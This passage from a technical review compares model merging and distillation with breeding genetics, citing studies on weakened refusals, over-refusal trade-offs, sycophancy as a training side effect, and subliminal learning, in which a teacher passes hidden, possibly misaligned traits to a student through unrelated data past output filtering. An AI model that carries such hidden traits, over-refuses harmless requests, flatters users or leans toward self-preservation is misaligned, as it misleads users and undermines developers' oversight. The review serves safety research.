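| Qwen2.5-3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 41.7 |
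| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 31.9 |

Distillation in the chat template weakened refusals in every row. Ordinary fine-tuning did similar damage in most of them, so the teacher is often not the cause. The training data contained no harmful requests, so it included none of the teacher's refusals and did nothing to preserve the student's own.

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template matters most, but their own data point to an interaction. They varied the two templates separately. For Gemma on SORRY-Bench, harmful requests succeeded 19.2% of the time when both models used plain text, 18.3% when only the student used the chat template, 16.9% when only the teacher did, and 51.4% when both did. The four-model subtraction that measures epistasis works here too:

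51.4 − 18.3 − 16.9 + 19.2 = 35.4 percentage points

Neither template change is harmful alone. One possible reason is that mismatched templates make the teacher's probabilities less useful, so the student learns less of everything.

Training a student on a teacher's refusals can also make the student less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three students on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. On a separate set of multilingual jailbreaks, the teacher gave unsafe answers 3.1% of the time. After training, the students' rate of unsafe answers rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma-2-2B, from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B, and from 12.5% to 13.9% for Llama-3-8B. The increase for Llama-3-8B was not statistically significant.

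The 21.6% result is higher than any average of 3.1% and 5.0%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the teacher's more nuanced answers, which discuss a sensitive topic without quite helping, caused the damage. A judge model put a third of the answers in this category. Removing them reduced or reversed the damage, although mathematical skill still declined. Forecasts based only on the teacher's and student's safety scores would not have predicted any of these results.

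### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Sometimes a student acquires a trait that its training data doesn't appear to contain. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. In their main experiment, they told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The effect can also transmit misaligned behaviour, which is a problem for developers who rely on filtering a teacher's outputs.

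It works mainly when the teacher and the student share a starting checkpoint. Cloud and colleagues explained this with an argument about a single training step. Let a be the teacher's small update to the shared weights, and let J hold the slopes of the model's outputs on the unrelated prompts with respect to each weight. The argument runs as follows:

1. The teacher's outputs on these prompts differ from the student's by about Ja.
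2. If the student minimises the squared difference, one step of size η changes its weights by ηJᵀJa.
3. The product of this change with the teacher's update is η(Ja)·(Ja), a sum of squares, so it can't be negative.

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's update. If the teacher's update was a small step along the gradient that increases some trait, the student's step will also increase that trait or leave it unchanged.

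For example, suppose a network has two weights that both start at 0, its output on an unrelated prompt is w₁ + w₂, and its trait score is 2w₁ + w₂. A teacher with the update (2, 1) outputs 3 on the unrelated prompt. With η = 0.1, the student moves by (0.3, 0.3) towards that output, and its trait score rises from 0 to 0.9. In a network with a different origin, the output might be w₁ − w₂ and the trait score −w₁ + 2w₂. A student with that origin moves by (0.3, −0.3) towards an output of 3, and its trait score falls by 0.9.

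The argument covers only one training step. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) followed a small digit classifier through its whole training. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra ones with no meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits, and the student learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Averaged over 100 runs, the student still classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

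The training signal behind this was weak. The cosine between the gradients for matching the teacher and for classifying digits averaged 0.0075, but it was positive in 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, though the student matched the extra outputs equally well. A milder method, which kept the student's outputs close to their original values early in training, left accuracy at 49%.

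In language models, the trait seems to pass from teacher to student as a steering vector added to the model's activations. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher a system prompt such as "You love cats" and measured the average change in its activations. Removing this direction while the teacher wrote its numbers prevented nearly all transfer. Adding it without the system prompt was enough to cause transfer.

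The student's activations shifted in a similar direction during training. Undoing that shift removed more than half of the trait, but not all of it.

This account predicts which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues tested preferences for 16 animals. For four of them, steering the original model by adding the teacher's direction never made it name the animal, and none of those four preferences transferred. The correlation between steering and transfer in Qwen2.5-7B was 0.75. A developer could run this check before any distillation, although a preference for peacocks steered well and still appeared only after ten passes through the data instead of two.

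Subliminal learning failed in several conditions:

- Full fine-tuning did not pass on the preferences in any of three language models, whereas low-rank adapters did.
- Plain gradient descent also failed, even when the student fitted the data about as well as it did with Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's step separately. A few weights with very large gradients seemed to drown out the trait's signal. Another group got plain gradient descent to work after tuning, but Blank and colleagues couldn't reproduce this.
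- Gemma-3-4B showed a much weaker effect than Qwen2.5-7B.
- Steering vectors from one model family did not reliably help to predict number sequences from another. Between two versions of OLMo-3-7B, one tuned for instructions and one for reasoning, they did help.

The one-step argument gives the direction of the effect but no minimum size, so it is consistent with the failure of plain gradient descent. The OLMo result suggests that the checkpoints may not have to be identical, although the experiment measured how well a vector predicts text, not whether a student acquires a trait.

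### A shared checkpoint in merging and distillation

Weight merging requires the parents to share a common ancestor so that their weights line up. Distillation doesn't require this for behaviour that appears in the training answers, which is why o1-mini could teach Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Distilling by matching token probabilities does require the teacher and student to have compatible vocabularies.

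A shared checkpoint allows teachers to pass hidden traits to the student through unrelated data. How close the models' weights are probably matters for both distillation and merging, since the one-step argument and the Taylor expansion behind additive merging both rely on small weight changes.

MOPD usually meets this condition, because developers start the specialists and the student from the same checkpoint. A programming teacher with a hidden misaligned trait could therefore influence the student through code alone. In Guo and colleagues' repair experiment, the compromised teacher supervised every SQL example, and the student was no more harmful than one trained with a clean SQL teacher. But that student began as a copy of the compromised model, so the experiment tested whether a harmful student would stay harmful, not whether a clean one would become harmful.

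The failures under full fine-tuning may not protect MOPD either. Blank and colleagues trained students on sampled text, but MOPD can use the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary, which carries far more information about the teacher. A developer could avoid the shared checkpoint by choosing a teacher from another model family, but could then no longer start the student from a merge.

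## Traits that change together

A developer who trains or merges for one trait usually changes others too. When Reflection used reinforcement learning on Beam's alignment expert, the expert refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. When breeders select for one trait and another changes too, they call the second change a correlated response and predict its size from the genetic correlation between the two traits.

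### Genetic correlation and correlated response

Every wheat plant has an additive genetic value for height, which is the sum of the additive effects of its gene variants, and another for ripening date. The genetic correlation is the ordinary correlation between these values across a population:

r_G = Cov(A_X, A_Y) / (σ_X × σ_Y)

Here A_X and A_Y are the genetic values for the two traits, and σ_X and σ_Y are their standard deviations. If σ is 6 cm for height and 2 days for ripening, and the covariance is 7.2, then r_G = 7.2/12 = 0.6.

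*Genetic Parameters of Methane Emission, Feed Efficiency, Feeding Behaviour, and Growth Traits*, a study of beef cattle, gives the textbook formula for the change in trait Y when a breeder selects on trait X. Per generation,

response in Y = r_G × i × accuracy × σ_Y

The selection intensity i is how far the chosen parents exceed the population mean in X, in standard deviations. Accuracy is how well the breeder's measurement of X reflects its genetic value, and equals the square root of heritability when the breeder selects on X itself. A heritability of 0.36 therefore gives an accuracy of 0.6. With i = 1.5, height rises by 1.5 × 0.6 × 6 = 5.4 cm per generation, and the wheat ripens 0.6 × 1.5 × 0.6 × 2 = 1.08 days later.

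The rule is simpler when responses are measured in genetic standard deviations. *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs* gives the correlated response as the direct response times r_G. Height rises by 0.9 standard deviations, so ripening rises by 0.54. Selecting on ripening instead would change height in the same proportion, because r_G is the same in both directions.

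### One gene or two

*Pleiotropy or linkage?* (Chebib and Guillaume, 2021) compares the two main causes of genetic correlation between two traits: *pleiotropy*, in which one gene affects both traits, and *linkage disequilibrium*, in which variants of separate genes tend to occur together. Recombination, the reshuffling of chromosomes between generations, can separate linked variants but not the two effects of a single gene.

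*A statistical framework for QTL hotspot detection* derives the genetic correlation between two traits in the simplest case, where one gene controls each trait and breeders cross a hybrid back to one of its parent lines. The correlation is ±(1 − 2r), where r is the share of offspring in which recombination separates the two genes. If the genes never separate, the correlation is ±1, the same as under pleiotropy, where one gene affects both traits. It is ±0.8 at r = 0.1 and zero when the genes are on different chromosomes, where r = 0.5. If several genes control each trait, their contributions to the correlation can cancel, so a correlation near zero doesn't prove that two traits have separate causes.

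In Chebib and Guillaume's simulations, linked pairs of genes maintained a lower correlation between traits than pleiotropic genes did, even without recombination, because each new mutation in a linked pair affected only one trait.

### Shared weights and shared training data

Networks have a counterpart to each cause. Let g_X and g_Y hold the slopes of two trait scores with respect to each weight. To first order, a task vector d changes the scores by g_X·d and g_Y·d. Over many task vectors with covariance matrix C, the correlation between the two changes is

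r = g_XᵀC g_Y / √(g_XᵀC g_X × g_YᵀC g_Y)

If both scores depend on the same weights, even random task vectors will change both scores together, and their correlation r is then the cosine between the two slope vectors. This corresponds to pleiotropy. If the scores depend on different weights, they can correlate only when fine-tuning tends to change both sets of weights at once. This corresponds to linkage, and the training data may be the cause. For example, many safety datasets might combine refusals with a formal tone.

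Measuring behaviour may not show whether two traits depend on the same weights or on different ones. Suppose a network has two weights, a task vector of (1, 1), and a slope of (2, 0) for refusal. The task vector raises refusal by 2 and formality by 1, whether the slope for formality is (1, 0) or (0, 1). Removing the change to the second weight leaves formality at +1 if its slope is (1, 0), but returns it to zero if its slope is (0, 1).

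### What a mixing weight can separate

A single mixing weight multiplies the whole task vector, so to first order it scales the effects on refusal and formality by the same factor. With a mixing weight of 0.5, the toy model gains 1 in refusal and 0.5 in formality, whether the cause resembles pleiotropy or linkage.

As with broad and narrow misalignment, rates that start at different levels can change by different amounts even when their log-odds shift equally. In this invented example, the full task vector adds 4 to the log-odds of refusing harmful requests, which start at −1, and to the log-odds of refusing harmless ones, which start at −5.

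| Mixing weight | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 5% |
| 0.75 | 88% | 12% |
| 1 | 95% | 27% |

Half of the task vector retains 77% of the parent's refusals of harmful requests and only 18% of its refusals of harmless ones. That may be a good compromise, but the two traits are still linked, because their log-odds rise together.

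Layer-wise merging, which gives each layer its own mixing weight, could separate two traits if their changes are in different layers. Sparse merging could separate them within a layer if it keeps the entries that matter to one trait and drops those that matter to the other. TIES keeps the largest entries, so it helps only if the wanted trait depends on larger changes than the unwanted one. DARE drops entries at random, so on average it affects both traits alike.

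Traits that depend on the same weights are harder to separate. If their slope vectors are parallel, any change to one trait changes the other. If the vectors only partly overlap, some direction still affects one trait alone. For example, with slopes of (2, 1) and (1, 0), increasing only the second weight raises the first trait and leaves the second unchanged. Finding such a direction requires measuring the slopes, and Hidekel and Raviv found that these can change quickly during fine-tuning. Nadaf's attempt to block broad misalignment during training also eliminated the narrow harmful behaviour, as we would expect if the two shared most of their directions.

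Developers can avoid some linkage between traits by training a separate parent for each one. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) reports that preference training for helpfulness also improved honesty and harmlessness, but that honesty training and harmlessness training weakened each other. In its tests, merging separately trained models gave results close to or better than training one model on all the data. The merges used random sparsification, filtering of the largest changes or a low-rank decomposition. With separate parents, the developer can set a mixing weight for each objective, but if the harmlessness update itself reduces honesty, merging will carry over that side effect.

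### Refusing harmful and harmless requests

Refusal and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) are the best-studied pair of safety traits, and they tend to rise together within a single training run. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B resisted over 90% of harmful prompts after fine-tuning on harmful prompts paired with refusals, but models trained this way also rejected more than 20% of prompts that only looked harmful. The paper's explanation is that the model represents the two kinds of prompt very similarly throughout training, so learning to refuse one carries over to the other. This is close to pleiotropy, with overlapping slopes for the two traits.

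The connection almost disappears across different models. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found a correlation of −0.032 between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.46 to +0.41, so a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible. Four of the models may explain why the overall correlation is so small.

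| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Llama and DeepSeek differ mainly in caution. A more cautious model complies with fewer harmful requests but refuses more harmless ones. Qwen and Airavata differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and a model that does this better makes fewer errors of both kinds. In a population of models that varies in both respects, the two patterns can cancel, leaving little correlation between the two error rates. The effects of several genes on a pair of traits can cancel in the same way.

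*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found the same contrast in 72 models. Safety violations and over-refusal were not significantly correlated overall, but within the safer model families, more cautious versions refused more harmless instructions.

Merges of one base model are closely related, so the trade-off within families is the better guide to them. The merges by Choudhary and colleagues fit this. Their base model, two parents and four merges rank in the same order by jailbreaks refused as by harmless requests refused, except that the top two swap places. These merges come from only one pair of parents, though, and researchers would need many merges from one base to estimate the correlation properly.

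### Sycophancy, honesty and cooperation

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured how 24 traits change together in two 9-billion-parameter Qwen models and Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Super. They strengthened one trait at a time, by prompting, fine-tuning on 50 example answers or reinforcement learning, and had a judge model score all 24. They then converted the scores to log-odds and measured changes in standard deviations. Untargeted traits typically changed about a quarter as much as the targeted one.

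Fine-tuning for one trait sometimes had unwelcome effects on others. Fine-tuning for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84, although correlations between human personality traits would suggest a decrease. Fine-tuning a model to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10.

Part of the change that traits share has little to do with which trait was chosen for fine-tuning. Qwen3.5-9B's compliance with harmful requests rose by an average of 0.56 across fine-tunes for other traits, and the average changes across all 24 traits had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the model and its pretrained version. Fine-tuning of almost any kind seems to undo some of the earlier safety training. Subtracting this common drift would give a better estimate of how strongly two traits are connected.

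Hunter and colleagues subtracted each method's average effect before looking for groups of traits that varied together. They found three groups, which were similar in all three models. One group contained sycophancy, narcissism, risk-taking and power-seeking. Another contained cooperation, rule-based ethics and honesty-humility, a personality trait that includes modesty. Sycophancy and honesty therefore don't appear to be two ends of one scale, although this analysis pooled prompted and trained models and left out refusal.

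Training a model to be sycophantic can also have only weak effects on other traits. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), fine-tuning on sycophantic data tended to make models more aware that they were being evaluated, but raised measures of misalignment by less than 5 percentage points.

Sycophancy can also be the side effect. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, apply the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average of a trait. For a trait that depends only on the text of an answer,

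change in average trait = Cov(ω, s)

where s is an answer's trait score and ω is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Suppose that half of a model's answers are correct, and that 60% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones agree with the user. If a training step multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.2 and of every wrong answer by 0.8, agreement rises from 50% to 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 52%. The reward never mentioned agreement.

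Soubki and colleagues tested this by training a small Qwen model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarding only correctness. When the suggestions were right 75% or 90% of the time, two of three training runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. One of three did so at 50%. At 10% or 25%, suggestions had almost no influence by the end of training. With the same model and reward, sycophancy therefore depended on how often the suggestions were right, which makes this more like linkage than pleiotropy.

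The equation matched the measured changes closely, with final averages within 0.016 of each other. But it needs the model's probabilities before and after each step, so it can explain a change only after it has happened, not forecast it.

### A matrix of trait transfer

The most detailed map of correlated responses comes from subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's preference from unrelated data. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, told a teacher that it loved, for example, Tokyo, and trained a student from the same checkpoint on number sequences the teacher wrote. They then asked the student ten questions about its favourite city and scored 30 cities as possible answers, not just Tokyo. For teacher trait z and student answer z′, the entry in the *trait-transfer matrix* is

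SL(z, z′) = average over questions of ln[p_student(z′) / p_base(z′)]

A value of 1 nat means training multiplied the answer's probability by about 2.7. Thirty teachers, each with its own student, form a 30 × 30 matrix.

Zhao and Zhong built such matrices for cities, animals and colours in 30 conditions, covering five models and several kinds of training data, including mathematics solutions and Python code. They sorted the traits into related groups, such as cities in one region or shades of one hue, and subtracted the row and column averages. In all 30 conditions, transfer to other traits in the same group was stronger than transfer between groups, by 0.03 to 5.8 nats.

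In 678 of 900 cases (75.3%), at least one of the 29 competing answers gained more than the teacher's own trait. The teacher's trait gained most in the other 24.7%, about seven times the 3.3% expected if every answer had been equally likely to gain most. Many of the competing answers' leads were also small, and only 46.4% of the 900 cases had a lead of more than 1 nat.

In one case, a teacher model preferred vermilion, but its student shifted mostly towards other reds. Compared with a control student, its log-probability rose by 10.9 nats for red, 6.2 for scarlet and only 0.2 for vermilion, although all the red shades had gained about equally early in training. Scarlet ended as the most likely answer even though red had gained more, with 83% of the probability shared among the 30 colours, compared with 17% for red.

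Group averages are easier to predict than values for single pairs of traits. For cities, the typical correlation between two models' matrices was 0.72 for group averages and 0.32 for single pairs. For animals, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.13.

Forecasts made before training did better. Zhao and Zhong measured how the teacher's prompt changed the teacher's activations just before it began to write, and called this change a *prompt-trait vector*. They added 0.3 times this vector to the untrained student's activations and recorded how much each answer's probability rose. Blank and colleagues had run this check on single preferences, and Zhao and Zhong extended it to every pair of traits. The table shows the correlation between the forecasts and the trait-transfer matrix for Qwen2.5-7B.

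| Student's training data | Colours | Cities | Animals | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number sequences | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Teacher's probabilities for numbers | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Teacher's probabilities for 100 arbitrary tokens | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The correlations range from 0.35 to 0.81, so the vectors account for between 12% and 66% of the variation. These correlations include each trait's transfer to itself, but for colours with number sequences, the correlation was still 0.74 without those entries.

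These traits are mostly harmless preferences. A model can name only one favourite colour, so making one answer more likely makes the others less likely. Refusal and honesty don't have to trade off in this way, so a matrix of safety traits might look quite different.

### Why direction matters

Unlike a genetic correlation, the trait-transfer matrix has a direction. A teacher that prefers emerald can raise a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald, but we can't infer from this how much a teacher that prefers green would raise a student's preference for emerald. A symmetric correlation would average the two effects and could hide the stronger one.

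To first order, training trait X should change trait Y as much as training Y changes X. A small step that raises X as fast as possible changes the weights by η g_X, where η is the step size and g_X is the gradient of X's score. It therefore changes Y by η g_X·g_Y, which stays the same if X and Y are swapped. Asymmetry can arise when longer training changes the gradients, when a score has no room to rise, or when the training data teach more than the intended trait. Blue was the base model's most likely answer for favourite colour, with 88.5% of the probability among the 30 answers, and its probability fell early in training with 29 of the 30 teachers.

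Hunter and colleagues tested symmetry by using the effect of B on A to predict the effect of A on B. The rank correlation was 0.56 for reinforcement learning but only 0.18 for fine-tuning on examples. This may be because their reinforcement learning rewarded the trait score itself, which is closer to following the score's slope, whereas written examples also teach style and content. A developer who wants to know whether a harmless fine-tune will weaken refusals therefore has to measure refusals after that fine-tune, because training a model to comply with harmful requests and seeing what else changes is a poor substitute.

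### Teachers with two traits

Zhao and Zhong also gave one teacher two favourite colours. They compared 50 *aligned* pairs, whose prompt-trait vectors pointed in similar directions (cosine of at least 0.10), with 50 *opposed* pairs (cosine of −0.10 or less). Before computing the cosines, they subtracted the average of all 30 colours' vectors from each vector. The control student learned from a teacher that was told it loved two colours but not which ones.

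| Compared with the control | Aligned pairs | Opposed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both colours higher | 44% | 34% |
| One higher, one lower | 22% | 58% |
| Both lower | 34% | 8% |
| Average gap between the two colours | 3.05 nats | 5.38 nats |

In opposed pairs, the preference for one colour usually rose and the other fell. In aligned pairs, the two preferences more often rose or fell together, so alignment did not guarantee that both would transfer. The average gain per colour was about 1.7 nats in both groups, but this depends on which colours were in the sample. When Zhao and Zhong gave each colour equal weight, aligned pairs gained 2.2 nats and opposed pairs gained 0.5.

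In an earlier hand-picked example, red gained 8.8 nats as the only favourite, 10.2 when paired with scarlet and 5.1 when paired with cerulean, a shade of blue. Scarlet gained 6.1 nats, while cerulean lost 4.2. Red's gain when paired with cerulean looks like one parent's trait prevailing in a merge.

The comparison with merging is loose, because both traits came from one prompt rather than two sets of weights. Each pair had only one training run, all 100 pairs shared one control, and the same colours appeared in many pairs. Zhao and Zhong therefore report no significance tests and don't claim that opposition caused the split.

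### Do side effects add up?

When a developer combines two changes that each affect a third trait, the simplest forecast for that trait is the sum of the two side effects. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this forecast in *PERSONA* using activation steering. Their steering vectors, unlike Sun and colleagues' personality vectors, leave the model's weights unchanged. They added vectors for inventiveness and nervousness and measured carelessness, which neither vector targets. A judge model scored each trait from 0 to 100.

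| Vector added | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |

The inventive vector raised carelessness by 0.7 points and the nervous vector raised it by 7.7. Adding both increases to the starting score of 2.8 gives 11.2, which equals the measured result.

The test is weaker than the perfect match suggests. One of the two side effects is close to zero, so almost any rule would give a forecast near 11. For instance, if we treat the scores as percentages and add the effects in log-odds, the forecast is 12.9, which a noisy judge might not distinguish from 11.2. Two vectors that each raised carelessness by 20 points would be a much better test. The result also may not hold for task vectors, which change how later layers process their inputs.

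Side effects on safety can't be inferred from a chain of correlations. Feng and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured how often harmful requests succeeded. The rate was 25.3% without steering, 29.1% with the careless vector and 29.8% with the inventive vector. The nervous vector lowered it to 21.1%, even though that vector also makes the model more careless. If these effects are additive, the inventive and nervous vectors together should give about 25.6%. Testing that prediction would be more useful for safety than the test on carelessness.

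## Forecasting a merge from measurements on the parents

Before merging two models, a developer can measure the angle between their task vectors, the size of each update, the gradients each model produces on sample data, and how well the base model already does the parents' tasks. Several groups have tested whether such measurements predict how well a merge works, and nearly all of them judged the merge by task accuracy. The best out-of-sample forecasts explain about half of the variation between merges.

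The studies also define success differently. Retention in its simplest form, the merged score divided by the parent's score, gives the merge credit for what the base model could already do. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates*, subtract the base model's score first:

retained gain = (merged − base) / (parent − base)

If a base model refuses 85% of harmful requests, a safer parent refuses 95%, and the merged model refuses 85%, simple retention is 89%, but the retained gain is zero because the merged model kept none of the parent's improvement.

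Tang and colleagues also describe MergeProbe, which uses the first 10% of an adapter's training to estimate how well it will merge. Refusal is one of its five domains. However, their results come from a simulator and small pilot runs that they built to show the expected ordering of methods, so the results are not evidence that this approach can predict refusal.

### Angles and sign conflicts

The cosine between two task vectors is the most obvious thing to measure, but it hardly distinguishes one pair of separately trained adapters from another. Updates that point the same way should reinforce each other and opposite updates should cancel, but separately trained adapters are usually close to perpendicular. *Mostly Reading* (2026), a study of adapters trained on single documents, compared 11,175 pairs and found cosines between 0.004 and 0.013.

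Two adapters can learn the same thing and still have updates whose cosine is near zero. An adapter's update is the product of two thin matrices, one of which starts random and limits which input directions the update can use. Two adapters with identical training signals but different random starts would have a cosine of roughly the adapter's rank divided by the number of inputs, which is about 0.002 for rank 8 and 4,096 inputs.

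Adapters that cover similar subjects tend to be close together geometrically. In *Mostly Reading*, an average of 71% of an adapter's six nearest neighbours came from its own domain, compared with 16% by chance. But a developer can't tell whether two adapters will merge well just from knowing that they cover similar subjects.

Counting sign conflicts adds little to what the cosine already shows. If the entries of two task vectors follow a bell curve, the share of weights that they move in opposite directions is arccos(cosine)/π. That share is 49.8% for a cosine of 0.0066, the average in *Mostly Reading*, and 45% for a cosine of 0.15. Most pairs of adapters would therefore conflict on almost half of their weights, whether or not they merge well. Conflicts among the largest entries might be more informative, since TIES keeps those entries.

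The largest direct test of the cosine between task vectors used image classifiers. In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP for 20 tasks and merged all 190 pairs with five rules. The correlation between this cosine and the merged model's accuracy was never above 0.08. With 190 pairs, a correlation below about 0.14 can't be distinguished from zero.

In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion for language models, but on much weaker evidence. They trained adapters for separate areas of factual knowledge on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, then merged two or three at a time, either by averaging the updates or by averaging their directions and lengths separately. Both methods scored about 0.5% for Llama and 1.2% for Mistral, and they infer that overlap between updates does not explain interference.

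The scores are too low to support this. In a separate check on three areas, Llama scored 0.7% without a specialised adapter and 12% with one, so the merged models had apparently lost nearly everything the adapters taught. The two rules are also too similar, because if two updates are equally long, both rules move the model in the same direction and differ only in how far.

Two papers on new merging rules report different findings about geometry. *DC Merge* (2026) reports that a measure of directional similarity correlates strongly with accuracy after merging, while *Orthogonal Yet Coupled* (2026) finds that staying closer to the parents' geometry doesn't necessarily give a better merge. These findings can both be true because *DC Merge* looks at the directions of the task vectors, which leave out the base model, while *Orthogonal Yet Coupled* compares full weights, which come mostly from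 the base model. By the full-weight measure, the base model itself is closer to the specialists than the best merge is.

### What the base model already knows

Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, found that the base model's existing knowledge was a better predictor. They gave 1,931 factual questions, each with eight possible answers, to Llama-3.2-3B, which answered 1,107 correctly. For each of the other 824 questions, they trained an adapter on a relevant Wikipedia passage. In 639 cases the model then gave the right answer. They repeatedly merged each of these adapters with a random set of others, typically 50, and recorded how often the corrected answer survived.

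Corrections survived more often when the base model had given its wrong answer only slightly more probability than the correct one. A threshold would produce this pattern, because merging weakens an update and a weakened update can still correct a small error. The adapters whose corrections survived had also raised the correct answer's probability more during training.

A second test used 81 adapters for various language tasks, each at least 99% accurate on its own task. Accuracy after merging was again higher on tasks where the base model was already accurate. Here the relationship is partly automatic, because Rahamim and colleagues scored raw accuracy after merging. If merging completely erased the effects of two adapters, and the base model's accuracy was 90% on the first adapter's task and 20% on the second's, the first would still look far more mergeable, even though the retained gain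 would be zero for both.

The corresponding measurement for refusal is the base model's log-odds of refusing each harmful request. If these are near zero, a small part of a safety update may be enough to make the model refuse, and a small part of a harmful update may be enough to make it comply. This is an extrapolation, because Rahamim and colleagues tested only task accuracy.

They conclude that mergeability depends mainly on the adapter itself rather than on its partners. Adapters that had survived every random merge also survived when all their partners came from groups that merged badly. But choosing adapters that never failed favours those with the largest margins, and merging 51 adapters averages out any one partner's peculiarities. When only two models are merged, the partner can determine the outcome, as it did for broad misalignment.

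### Size of the update

In the single-fact experiment, the size of an update barely predicted its mergeability, with a rank correlation of 0.10. The correlation was 0.09 for the update's largest singular value, which measures its size along its strongest direction.

An unusually large update may be a warning sign that an adapter will merge poorly, even though size doesn't help to rank ordinary updates. Among the 81 task adapters, those with mergeability scores below 0.2 had an average update size of 1.15, while the averages for the other groups ranged from 0.57 to 0.73.

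Size has had only one test on a safety trait, Choudhary and colleagues' rerun with fewer training examples, and that didn't isolate its effect.

### Gradients and fitted combinations

Zhou and colleagues measured 28 properties of every pair of image classifiers. These covered the geometry of the task vectors, as well as the models' internal activations and their gradients on ten sample images per task. Pairs whose gradients were far apart tended to merge worse, with correlations of −0.06 to −0.26 depending on the merging rule.

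The researchers describe this as gradient alignment, but the direction of the gradients seems to matter very little, since their cosine had a correlation of at most 0.09. When two gradients are nearly perpendicular, the distance between them depends mainly on their lengths, so the useful signal may be that one model still has a large gradient.

Because no single measurement worked for every rule, Zhou and colleagues fitted a separate weighted sum of all 28 for each rule. They held out one task at a time, fitted the weights on pairs of the other 19 tasks, and ranked the 19 pairs that included the held-out task. This resembles choosing a partner for a new model in practice. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual results for two versions of CLIP. The TSV (task singular vectors) rule removes overlap between the updates' main directions.

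| Merging rule | Best single measurement, ViT-B/16 | Fitted sum, ViT-B/16 | Fitted sum, ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding task vectors | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Linear average | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| TSV | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| TIES | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| DARE | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The fitted sums account for 20% to 49% of the variation. The single-measurement column somewhat overstates how well one measurement predicts, because the best of 28 was chosen after the fact, using all 190 pairs at once. Removing the six gradient measurements lowered the average correlation the most, by 0.15 for ViT-B/16 and 0.13 for ViT-B/32.

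A predictor fitted for one merging rule may fail for another. Linear averaging, TSV and DARE shared the same five most important measurements, while TIES and plain addition shared a different five. The product of the two models' activations was the best single predictor for TSV, with a correlation of 0.57, but its correlation for TIES was −0.08.

These scores can't forecast a refusal rate. Zhou and colleagues fitted them to rank pairs, and when they fitted the sum to predict the accuracies themselves, the held-out correlation fell to about 0.15. The outcome was also averaged over both parents' tasks, so it can't show which parent's traits survived. Choudhary and colleagues' linear merge kept most of one parent's refusals and little of the other's ability to classify, and the reverse would have given the same average.

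### Merging public checkpoints

Researchers usually design the parents in these experiments, giving each a clear task and similar training. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, instead took 12 public fine-tunes of each of four Llama and Qwen models. They merged 15 random subsets at each size from 2 to 10, plus all 12 together, and tested the merged models on 16 benchmarks. The table shows the average change in accuracy from the base model, in percentage points. Iso-C is a merging rule that gives every main direction of the combined update equal strength.

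| Models merged | Adding task vectors | TIES | TSV | Iso-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.11 | −1.41 | −0.47 |
| 6 | +0.74 | +0.18 | −2.04 | −1.97 |
| 12 | +1.02 | +0.13 | −2.36 | −5.36 |

The midparent value, the average of the parents' scores, is a poor forecast here. The 12 checkpoints scored on average 1.11 points below their base model, but merging them all by adding task vectors produced a model that scored about 1 point above the base, and so about 2.1 points above the parents' mean.

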